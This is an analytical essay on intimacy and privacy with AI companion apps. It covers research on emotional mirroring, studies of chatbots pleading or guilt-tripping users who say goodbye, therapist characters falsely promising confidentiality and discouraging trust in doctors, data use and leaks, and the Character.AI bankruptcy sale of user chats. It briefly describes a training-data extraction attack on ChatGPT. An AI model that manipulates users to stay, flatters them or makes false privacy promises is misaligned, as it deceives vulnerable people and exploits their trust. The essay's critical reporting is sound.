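A chatbot can quickly make a user feel understood by answering a sad message with a sad reply. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) looked for this mirroring in screenshots posted in 2022 and 2023 to Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. A summary of the paper gives the sample as 17,822 emotionally charged dialogues. The figures below come from an older version, with a sample of more than 30,000 conversations.

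Software scored users' messages and the chatbots' replies for eight emotions. For each extra point of joy in a user's message, the reply scored about 0.33 points higher on joy. The increase was 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. Changes in emotion across a chatbot's replies also matched the changes in its own user's messages better than those of a user picked at random, so the chatbots weren't just replying cheerfully to everyone.

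The chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than their users, and less anger and disgust. When users wrote something strongly sexual or violent, the chatbots played along roughly 60 to 70% of the time and refused less than 10% of the time. Someone who tries out a fantasy will therefore often get a reply that invites them to continue. These percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the replies and agreed with human raters only 61% of the time.

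Chu and colleagues call this emotional closeness an inevitable by-product of training chatbots on people's preferences. That is plausible, but they observed finished chatbots and didn't compare different kinds of training. A language model also tends to continue a text in its existing tone, so some mirroring would probably occur without preference training. Either way, it can happen without anyone at a platform requesting it.

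The screenshots are also an unrepresentative sample, because people post exchanges that are funny, shocking or touching, and usually only about five messages long. The models were far weaker than today's. The study also didn't test whether mirroring led anyone to disclose more, so the evidence for that link still comes from psychological research on conversations between people.

### Memory and unprompted messages

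A memory feature lets an AI partner return to something the user said weeks earlier. When the chatbot Nell asks her user Dennis whether the anniversary was as bad as he had feared, she seems to have been paying attention. He doesn't have to explain about his wife again, so his next disclosure can begin where the last one stopped.

Companies design this feature but have less control over how the model uses a note. Nell might, for example, bring up the hospital during a chat about football. Many of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed liked being remembered, but one man said it would feel "scary" if his AI partner suddenly used his real name, and another was uneasy that he couldn't erase individual memories. Recall may make some people more careful by reminding them that there is a record.

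Unprompted messages are also a design choice. A language model produces text only when another program runs it, so a company has to build software that runs it at a set hour or after the user has been away for a while. The messages reach people when they hadn't planned to talk. If Nell asks Dennis at seven in the morning how he slept, he may tell her about a bad night he would otherwise have forgotten by evening.

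There is little evidence on how well this works. One woman's AI partner comforted her after a nightmare and asked her to message him before going to sleep. Although he asked during a conversation, the request could have a similar effect by giving her a regular time to talk late at night. Another woman kept receiving texts about a romance app's activities and promotions after deleting her account. She could recognise these as advertising, which is harder to do with an affectionate message from a character, even if the company sends it for the same reason.

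### Appeals when the user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the software a signal that they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in about 12% of conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and 23% with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose above half in very long conversations.

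To test how companion apps respond when a user leaves, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used an emotional appeal to keep the user from leaving, such as complaining of neglect or hinting that there was more to tell. They found such appeals in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish.

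In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and said goodbye. Jessie replied with an ordinary farewell or one of five appeals to stay, chosen at random. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
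|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every appeal kept people talking longer, but none made the conversation more enjoyable. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the more forceful appeals made people angry enough to argue. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after an appeal, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Over 40% of people answered politely, as if leaving would be rude. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

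The direct effect on disclosure looks small. Even after the hint, people wrote an average of only 17 more words, and the researchers didn't report whether any of those words were personal. But Jessie was a stranger to them. Guilt made no difference in the experiment, but it might make a large one to somebody who has said good night to the same AI partner for a year. A few extra minutes of conversation every night would also add up.

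De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the appeals come from training, developers' instructions or something else. The companies have a motive, since they earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. Some of the appeals may be incidental, because the researchers picked popular characters at random on several of these apps, and a character written to be possessive will object when the user leaves. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such appeals, at least with a single character built for well-being.

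### False promises of confidentiality

A user who hesitates may ask the chatbot itself whether sharing is safe. One woman interviewed by Ma and colleagues wanted to send a photo of herself to her AI partner, which ran on ChatGPT, but worried about privacy. The chatbot told her not to worry and said, "I won't store it". She then sent a picture of herself in a new dress by the sea.

The language model that wrote this promise couldn't keep it, because it has no control over the software that saves the chat history. The promise was true only in the sense that the model itself retains nothing, but the woman wanted to know whether anyone would keep her picture. She also described finding a setting, "hidden away in a corner", that would stop the company from training on her conversations. She felt she had been deceived all along.

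Therapist characters make bigger promises, including confidentiality. The Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint June 10* (2025), which other organisations also signed, accuses Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio of letting "therapy bots" falsely claim licences, experience and confidentiality. An article about the complaint, *Coalition alleges that AI therapy chatbots are practicing medicine without a license*, quotes one such claim: "of course everything you say to me is confidential". The article notes that both companies' terms allow them to use chats for purposes including product development and marketing.

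The Consumer Federation of America and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, both consumer groups, tested five therapy chatbots on Character.AI. According to the Federation's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026), several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals. One tester also described "excessive flattery". If a chatbot promises to keep secrets and also puts a user off doctors, the user can lose the main alternative to confiding in it.

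During the groups' testing, a therapist character called the user's privacy its "top priority" and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, traces the quotation to a notice that a coalition of state attorneys general filed in Character.AI's bankruptcy on 14 October 2026. Yet the company trains its models on users' interactions, according to its own documentation, which Jones cites.

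Probably no one at Character.AI wrote that promise. Human therapists normally explain confidentiality to new clients, and a model trained on many such conversations will tend to produce the same words when it plays a therapist. Unlike a human therapist, the character has no licence to lose if the promise is broken, and its promise doesn't bind the company's software. Romantic characters can easily make similar promises based on love stories, where lovers keep each other's secrets.

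False assurances can also be deliberate. The reciprocal chatbot in the trial by Zhan and colleagues had instructions to assure people of confidentiality, even though the researchers were logging the conversations. Ragab and colleagues also studied romantic chatbots whose assurances contradict the platforms' privacy policies, so the problem extends beyond characters playing therapists.

In terms of the privacy calculus, a false assurance lowers the user's estimate of the chance of exposure without changing the actual chance. The privacy policy may be accurate, but the user saw it months ago, if ever, whereas the promise comes from a trusted partner when the user is deciding what to disclose. *INTIMA* (2025), a set of tests for companion-like behaviour in chatbots, lists freedom from rejection and from breaches of confidence among the things that make people attached to AI companions, though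 users can feel safe from these even when they are not.

Some people on a role-play platform surely know that a promise from an invented therapist is just part of the story. But they can still describe real symptoms to the therapist, and the story gives them no reason to think about the company's servers. The size of the promise's effect is unknown, because no experiment described here varied the promise alone.

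AI partners can also mislead people about privacy without saying anything false. One woman felt guilty about posting intimate conversations with her AI husband online without asking him. The chatbot said it forgave her, told her that some things should stay private because they were "sacred", and offered to go through her posts and decide what to delete. This was sensible advice about sharing with strangers online, but it treated the conversations as private between the two of them, although the platform also had access to every message.

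Chatbots can also discourage disclosure. A man who used Character.AI stopped sending photos of his face because the chatbot told him he couldn't attach a real person. He thought the AI didn't like it, but the wording sounds more like a platform rule about images of real people. The rule may not have been meant to protect his privacy, but it had that effect. Like the woman in the new dress, he did what his chatbot suggested.

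### When encouragement becomes manipulation

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that AI companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a product, though they accept that the apps may also provide cheap and accessible support. The strongest form of this argument is that the platform profits from the same need that makes the user easy to influence. Dennis thinks Nell asks about his sleep for his sake, but if the company has found that the question keeps people subscribed, it also serves a purpose he doesn't know about. The farewell experiments show that such techniques can keep people in a conversation after they have said they want to leave, even when they don't enjoy it more. The US Federal Trade Commission, as De Freitas and colleagues quote it, describes manipulative designs as "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy", and these techniques seem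 to fit that description.

The best reply to the charge of manipulation is that most of these techniques are ordinary parts of good company. We would call a person kind if they asked thoughtful questions, shared our mood and remembered our troubles. Adults choose AI partners because they want this, and one that never asked Dennis anything would be no use to him. Some people may even want a clingy partner. Profit alone doesn't make kindness manipulative, since human therapists charge for it too. And if a habit merely emerged from a model's training, it's hard to say who is manipulating anyone.

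Even if a company didn't intend its characters to plead with people who say goodbye, the pleading becomes company policy once the company finds out, sees that it lengthens conversations and leaves it alone.

The rest of the reply is right about much ordinary warmth. A useful test is whether a technique would still work if the user knew its purpose. Dennis would probably still answer a question about his sleep if he knew the question helped sell subscriptions, because talking about his sleep helps him. The promise to keep a photo private would fail at once. The hint about one more thing to say would also fail if the user knew there was nothing in particular to hear.

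Users' own reactions are a poor substitute for this test. The hint kept people longest, but it made them no more eager to stop using the app than an ordinary farewell did. People were also comfortable with the reciprocal chatbot that was collecting their details.

For dependent users, however, the test is too lenient. Dennis might understand why Nell pleads with him to stay and still be unable to leave, because he won't sleep if he does. Telling him how the technique works doesn't make it fair to use on him. How Nell responds when he refuses also matters. She can reasonably ask once how he is managing with the life insurance money. If she turns cold when he changes the subject, or asks again every night until he answers, she is using his dependence to get the information.

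## What happens to the disclosures afterwards

If Dennis gives in and tells Nell what he did with the life insurance money, the platform has to use his answer to run the conversation. Anything else the company does with it, such as training a model, choosing advertisements or selling the records, is a secondary use. The answer can also leak, and a court can order the company to hand it over.

Outsiders seldom see what companies do with these disclosures, and even regulators have had to demand the information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies that offer AI companions to explain how they make money from engagement, what they do with users' messages and how they share data with third parties.

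### What the policies permit

The best-known early review is from February 2024, when Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, examined 11 romantic chatbots and gave all of them a privacy warning. Ten might share or sell personal data, and only about half gave every user the right to delete theirs. One app, Romantic AI, contacted trackers (outside services that follow people's behaviour, often for advertising) more than 24,000 times in a minute.

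Two years later, *The Governance of Intimacy*, by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, still found policies that broadly permitted data sharing and, in some cases, allowed staff to read chats. The two reviews covered different apps and addressed different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the industry improved in between.

A privacy policy describes what a company allows itself to do, which may be much more than it actually does. Lawyers tend to write these policies broadly so that the company won't have to ask users for permission again later. This still matters to users because the company can start doing everything the policy permits if it runs short of money or gets a new owner.

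### Training

A company that trains a model on chats adjusts the model's internal settings to make it better at predicting similar text. The model doesn't keep a file of Dennis's confession, but it can reproduce some of the text it was trained on. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce passages from its training data, including real people's contact details, by asking it to repeat one word forever. Those passages came from the public web. Models are most likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, so a model probably wouldn't repeat Dennis's one sentence about the hospital word for word.

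A company can quickly erase a chat from its servers, but if the chat has been used to train a model, the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without that chat.

Replika provides the clearest case from a companion app. In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the company behind the app. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no working age check. The fine was for these violations and did not depend on any user's secrets having become public. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model, including what data it used and whether it had anonymized the data.

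Character.AI also trains on users' conversations, so anyone who buys its models gets something derived from the chats. The Consumer Federation of America raised this with the judge in the company's bankruptcy. It cited model deletion, a remedy that requires a company to destroy a model built on data it shouldn't have used (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*).

### Human readers

Companies employ people to read conversations because software is bad at judging the quality of replies, and because someone has to check the messages that a filter flags. In August 2025, contract workers told Business Insider that they had read real conversations between Meta's chatbots and users, some of whom had treated the chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. The workers saw names, phone numbers and explicit photos. Meta replied that it had strict rules on access and limited what contractors could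 see.

Business Insider did not report that any of the workers had misused what they read. For some users, having a stranger read about their sex life is already a harm, even if the stranger soon forgets it. A reader could also recognise someone or copy a picture. The risk from any one reader is small, but the total risk grows with the number of contractors, who may work from home in several countries for firms the user has never heard of.

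### Advertising

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. The change took effect on 16 December in most countries. Users could avoid this only by not talking to the AI. Meta said it wouldn't base advertising on conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation.

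These exclusions protect a good deal, but they don't cover bereavement, loneliness or money. If Dennis told such a chatbot that he had some savings and nobody to talk to, he might start seeing advertisements for investments or dating sites. Advertisers wouldn't have to read his messages, because they normally describe the kind of customer they want and the company finds the people who fit.

Using these disclosures to target advertisements could be harmless or even useful, as when a widower sees an advertisement for a bereavement group. It is more worrying when the advertiser benefits from someone being tired or distressed. For example, people are easier to sell a bad loan to when they have barely slept, and their chat history can show when that happens. There is no public evidence that Meta or any companion platform targets people in this way.

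### Leaks

A single security mistake can expose what users disclose. In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found an unprotected server belonging to the developer of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. Anyone with the server's address could read what passed through it. It exposed about 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from more than 400,000 people, and much of the material was sexual. The developer fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

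The exposed records contained no names or email addresses, but they included IP addresses and device identifiers, which somebody could match against data from other leaks. Cybernews could not tell whether criminals had found the server first.

Criminals can use such material for blackmail. In an older case, a hacker stole the therapy notes of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 patients received emails threatening to publish their notes unless they paid. Someone with an AI partner could face the same threat, and perhaps a worse one if a spouse doesn't know the partner exists. Unlike a therapist's notes, a chat history is also in the person's own words.

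### Courts and police

Conversations with a doctor, lawyer or therapist usually have some legal protection from disclosure in court, but conversations with a chatbot generally don't. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that a lawsuit could force the company to produce users' most sensitive chats.

The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written. In May 2025 a judge ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. That duty ended in September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' side 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

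The publishers' lawyers had to keep the material confidential, and any one user's chance of being in the sample was tiny. But romantic conversations with ChatGPT that users deleted that summer had not been erased, even though those users had nothing to do with the dispute.

Police can get a particular person's chats with a warrant. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it described as the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Investigators suspected a man of running child abuse websites, and he had told an undercover agent about some of his prompts. Most people would want the police to have this power, but it is more troubling when an investigator reads role-play. An invented assault can look like a confession, and the user may have to show in court that it was a sexual fantasy. Even a false suspicion could expose the rest of the user's chat history.

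### Why removing names isn't enough

Companies often say that they remove names before they share or study conversations. This can work well for a single message, since thousands of people could have written "I wasn't there when she died." It works less well for months of messages, because each ordinary detail rules out most of the people who could have written the rest.

Suppose Dennis lives in a city with a million adults. The fractions below are invented, but they aren't extreme.

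| What the chats reveal | Share of the remaining people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| He is a widower in his fifties | 1 in 200 | 5,000 |
| He works at a bus depot | 1 in 500 | 10 |
| His wife died that spring | 1 in 10 | 1 |

This calculation doesn't yet include his bad knee, his distant son or the hospital's phone call at four in the morning. A colleague from the depot would recognise him from any two of these details. His son would too, and would then learn how his mother died and what his father says about him.

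In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by its customers with numbers in place of names. Within days, reporters at The New York Times identified number 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname. An ordinary evening's conversation with an AI partner is more revealing than her searches were.

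The reporters had to do this by hand. In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of several hundred Reddit users and asked it to guess personal details such as where they lived and what they earned. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and current models are far more capable. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says in Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, that many people don't realise how easily several months of detailed conversation with a companion can identify them.

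A company could protect people better by splitting their histories into single messages and deleting the links between them. Researchers could still use the messages to count how often people mention grief. But nobody could use them to continue a relationship, because an AI partner has to combine details from different messages, such as that the same user is a widower, works at a depot and has a bad knee. A business that sells its companion service as a going concern therefore has to sell the histories intact.

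### Character.AI goes up for sale

By autumn 2026, Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month while it fought lawsuits and investigations over the safety of its chatbots. On 12 October it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts under a court's supervision.

The company planned to sell nearly everything it owned. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell "free and clear", meaning the buyer would get the assets without most of the claims against the seller. The rule exists because few buyers would bid for a bankrupt company if they had to take on its old debts. It is much less clear whether the seller's privacy promises also stop applying.

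By 13 October, Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's technology, but the deal excluded the app and the users' chats. Unless another buyer took those, the company might have had to close the service.

On 14 October, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general told the court they had serious concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices. Oregon's announcement, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Nguyen, 2026), called for protections for children and other users in any sale.

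On 27 October the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on which personal data a company may sell and on what terms. As Smalley reported three days later, the Trustee called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous". In the filing, the Trustee also quoted one of the company's chatbots promising a user confidentiality.

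The Trustee had good reason to find the policy ambiguous. The company told users that it did "not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But the policy also let it disclose information during a merger or a "sale of company assets", in the wording recorded by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. These statements are consistent if the company would never sell data on its own but might sell it as part of the whole business, though few people who read the first statement would expect that exception.

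This ambiguity matters legally because section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code restricts sales of personal data by a company whose policy forbids transferring it to outsiders. Such a company can sell the data only in a way that fits the policy, or after an ombudsman is appointed and a hearing is held. If the policy allows the transfer, the company can argue that it needs no ombudsman, and Character.AI argued that its policy allowed it. The rule applies to the policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing. Character.AI had updated its policy on 1 July, when, according to the Trustee, it was already "actively seeking to sell its assets". The Trustee therefore wanted to know what earlier versions had told users about a sale and how the company had announced the change.

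Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia joined the Trustee's request on 29 October, as Rijo (2026) reports in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*. At a hearing the next day, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), which cites the legal news service MLex.

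On 4 November the judge approved the rules for the auction. The next day the company filed a standard contract for prospective buyers of the app and the other assets that Disney was leaving behind. The contract included none of the nine conditions that the states had set in October for whoever acquired the platform and its data, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Under the contract, a state investigation would also not count as a serious problem with the assets.

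### The mysterious bidder

Somebody registered Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC in Delaware on 13 November. A day later, Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder for the platform, with an offer to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's liabilities. The offer set a minimum price for the auction, and in return the bidder would receive $350,000 if the company sold to somebody else.

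Character.AI then asked the court on 19 November to let it keep the bidder's financial backer secret. It argued that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy, as Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Investors often want such secrecy, but here it meant that millions of people could not have found out who was about to own their conversations.

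The judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder in the last week of November, on condition that the company name its backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. By then the court had ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman after all. According to Giella, both the ombudsman and the Trustee had objected to the choice of bidder, and both withdrew their objections once they knew who the backer was. This did not mean that they had approved the sale of the chats.

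### The states' objection

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject the terms of the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) summarises their case. The sale would cover the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The histories include sexually explicit conversations and conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, along with risk scores for users the company had flagged.

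The states' figures are numbers of accounts, so they don't show how many people are in love with a chatbot. Many of the accounts probably contain little except fan fiction. The figures also leave out users in other countries.

Smirks and Pangs had signed its contract on 16 November. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main provisions, and the attorneys general describe what they fear a buyer could do with the chats.

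| Terms of the November contract | What they could mean for a user |
|---|---|
| The court must approve the transfer of chats "without requiring any further consent" | Nobody has to ask the user before the records move |
| The buyer makes no commitment on privacy or safety after the sale | It could use old chats for new purposes unless the law or the court stopped it |
| The buyer need not follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, according to the states | The user may have no say once the sale closes |
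| Nothing stops the buyer from passing the data on | Another company could get the chats without the user hearing of it |
| The buyer isn't liable for conversations that took place before the sale | Someone harmed by an old conversation would have to pursue the bankrupt company |
| The seller's assurances about consent, age checks and minors lapse at the sale | The buyer would have little reason to find out later whether they were true |

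The contract also required a court order that put no duties on the buyer beyond those it had accepted. The judge could still add conditions, but Smirks and Pangs might then have been free to withdraw.

In October, before the contract existed, Saubestre said she expected a buyer to be bound by the old privacy policy unless users agreed to a change. The states read the signed terms as freeing the buyer from that policy, and their reading is the better guide to what Smirks and Pangs was asking for, though a court might not grant it. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*. That goes too far if the attorneys general are right that privacy laws still apply in bankruptcy. Federal law, for instance, bars companies from sharing data about children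 under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

Besides the chats, the buyer would get the AI models, the app and the company's accounts with advertising networks, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*. It could then use old conversations for model training or advertising without buying anything else. Smirks and Pangs has not announced any plan to do so.

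### The auction and the company's reply

The auction took place on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, as reported in The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The rest was "non-cash consideration". Even if all the cash had been for the American accounts, it would have come to less than $1.20 per account. Disney won its licence for the $20 million it had offered.

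The company answered its critics the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), denying that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, and that it was transferring the records so that people could still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. It said it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. The company also described Smirks and Pangs as committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards.

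Much of this reply is reasonable. If the platform had closed or the buyer had received an empty app, every user with an AI partner on Character.AI would have lost that partner at once, and some would have suffered badly. A dependent user might well prefer a sale to a stranger over a deletion that fully protected their privacy.

But the argument from continuity applies only to people who still use the service. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly active users, according to the Trustee's filing, out of the 163 million people who had ever used it. Some of the others may come back, but most have no ongoing conversation for the buyer to continue, and their old chats could be just as intimate. The company could have moved active accounts automatically and asked former users whether to move theirs.

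Excluding minors is a real concession that removes the part of the sale that had caused the most anger, but it leaves gaps. Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, so the most revealing chats by minors date from that year or earlier. Anyone who was 17 then will be an adult by 31 December 2026, when the company expects to complete the sale. The announcement excludes the accounts of "under-18 users", which may not cover what an 18-year-old wrote at 16. The states had asked the court to protect chats that people created as minors. Children who gave a false age when they signed up could also be missed. The announcement did not specify what would happen to the excluded records, which would presumably stay with the bankrupt company until someone deleted them.

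The new owner's promise about privacy standards may be sincere, since it wants 12 million people to keep talking for two hours a day and has good reason not to frighten them. But a promise in a press release is much easier to abandon than a contract or a court order, and the new owner could also run out of money or resell the platform.

### What the court had decided by early December

The court moved its hearing on the sales from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December. As of 6 December, it had approved neither sale, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Therefore, no chats had passed to Smirks and Pangs under the deal.

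North Carolina's attorney general said in a statement, described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), that the ombudsman must report to the court on the privacy problems and propose protections before any assets are sold. The ombudsman only advises the judge, Brendan Shannon, who makes the decision.

The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe suggests what such a process can achieve. When it went bankrupt in March 2025, the company held the DNA data of millions of customers. In its opinion on the company's sale, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered objections from several states and the recommendations of an ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards. The court allowed the sale to a non-profit led by one of the company's founders. The non-profit had promised to follow the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their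 data.

Judge Shannon could ask for similar commitments. Smirks and Pangs might refuse them, but a second bidder, Immersive Holdings, was ready to buy the platform for $22.5 million in cash and other consideration if the first deal fell through. The court therefore had some room to insist on better terms without forcing the service to close, provided Immersive would accept them.

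## Can a dependent user consent, and withdraw?

Any company that ends up with a user's chats can answer complaints by pointing out that the user agreed to the terms. Dennis agreed on the evening he installed the app, by ticking a box beside a document he didn't open. How much his agreement permits depends partly on what he thought he was keeping private.

He told Nell about the night in the hospital and wants Nell to remember it, but he would be ashamed if his son read about it and angry if an advertiser used it. Other users make similar distinctions. One Reddit user quoted by Azam and colleagues compared the memories that AI companies store to "surveillance in my home when I am talking to my friends". Another cancelled a subscription and deleted everything after reading that the company would train on role-play chats, because "that's MY story". Neither had been trying to keep anything from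 the chatbot, but they objected to someone else having what they had shared, or to the company using it for another purpose.

### Information in its setting

These reactions fit the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). The theory holds that every social setting has norms about what information people may gather there and whom they may share it with. Gathering or sharing information against those norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may share a patient's symptoms or family history with colleagues to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

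Whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it is shared, such as in confidence or for payment. Changing one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Dennis sends Nell a sentence about the hospital so that she will comfort him. If the company feeds the same sentence to its advertising system, the recipient and purpose change.

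The theory is harder to apply when the confidant is software run by a company. A human lover betrays a secret by telling someone else, and that is when the information goes where it shouldn't. With Nell, there is no separate act of telling the company, because it already has Dennis's message before the model generates her reply. Applying the theory therefore requires treating the company as two recipients, one that runs the conversation and one that sells advertising, even if both use the same database.

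It is also unclear which setting's norms apply. Lovers normally keep intimate conversations private, while software companies routinely study customers' behaviour to improve their products. An AI partner belongs to both settings, so a company that trains on love letters can claim to be following normal practice, and after ten more years users might even expect it. A sensible way to decide is to ask what people come to the setting for. Dennis comes for comfort. Storing his message helps with that, but selling it doesn't, and he would say less if he expected a sale. However, this is a moral judgement that current customs alone can't settle.

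### Owning a secret together

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed another theory, communication privacy management, to explain how people handle secrets with each other. According to the theory's research centre, the CPM Center, people who share private information still expect to control it, and whoever they tell becomes a co-owner responsible for it. The two have rules, such as "don't tell Mum". If the confidant breaks one, the resulting "boundary turbulence" can damage the relationship and change whom the person trusts next.

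Companies can also be co-owners of private information. EBSCO's reference article *Communication privacy management theory* lists corporations alongside doctors, and explains that co-owners need to negotiate shared rules for passing the information on.

Dennis can't really negotiate with anybody. Nell will probably agree to any rule he proposes, but she doesn't control the server. The company does, but he can only accept or reject its terms as a whole. Chiu and Foote (2026), who interviewed 15 users of companion apps, call the problem with Nell "simulated co-ownership". Some of their interviewees treated the chatbot as a joint owner of what they had told it. One was content for the chatbot to share it with "whatever tech family she feels comfortable with".

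Turbulence also takes a different form with a chatbot. Between people, it usually means that someone shared private information. Several of Chiu and Foote's interviewees worried less that the platform would misuse their chats than that it would lose them, since a chatbot without its history would have to start the relationship again. A user with that fear has a good reason never to delete their chats.

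### A diary, a therapist and a spouse

Users often compare an AI partner with older confidants, and each comparison is partly right.

| Confidant | Who else may learn the secret | What restrains them | How to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | Anyone who finds it | A drawer, a lock and good manners | Burn it |
| Therapist | Supervisors, insurers and sometimes a court | Professional rules, the law and a licence | Leave; the duty of confidentiality continues |
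| Spouse | Anyone the spouse tells | Love, shame and some protection in court | Separate, though the spouse will remember |
| AI partner | The platform, its suppliers and any later owner | The platform's terms and general privacy law | Delete the history or the account, and perhaps lose the partner |

Writing to an AI partner, alone and late at night, feels like writing in a diary. But an AI partner asks what happened next, and what the user writes is sent outside the home.

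Therapists and AI partners both ask questions and keep records, but therapists are bound by professional confidentiality rules. Nissenbaum (2007) points to such rules in law and medicine as cases where a profession has spelled out its norms. No comparable code binds an AI partner, even one that plays a therapist.

People with AI partners might most naturally compare them to a spouse. One man told Ma and colleagues that American courts can't compel one spouse to testify against the other, and that conversations with an AI have no such protection. He was roughly right, though the spousal rule has exceptions. In everyday life, however, a spouse is often the greater risk. Chiu and Foote's interviewees felt safer with a chatbot because it had no friends to gossip with. They had a point about gossip, but a chatbot's records, unlike a spouse's memory, can be copied or sold with a business.

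### Privacy worries from sign-up to exit

These comparisons don't account for how the relationship changes over time. Azam and colleagues examined how privacy worries change between joining a platform and leaving it. They started from 21 companion apps, found 79 related Reddit forums, and searched them for terms such as "privacy", "tracking", "memory" and "delete account". The search produced 2,909 posts from 7 November 2024 to 7 November 2025. ChatGPT helped sort the posts by relevance, and a researcher checked its labels. The team then grouped the complaints by the stage at which they mattered most, and found four patterns.

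Users resented entry checks that required identity documents, selfies or face scans "just to talk to imaginary characters", as one put it. Another pointed out that nobody can quickly replace a leaked passport. A third had been excited to try a companion until it asked for access to their email, which they thought was something for an assistant to handle, not a companion.

After people had confided in a chatbot, they began to see the chats as something like a diary and worry about who could read them. One user asked which developers and support staff had access, and what would happen if a user later got a job at the company.

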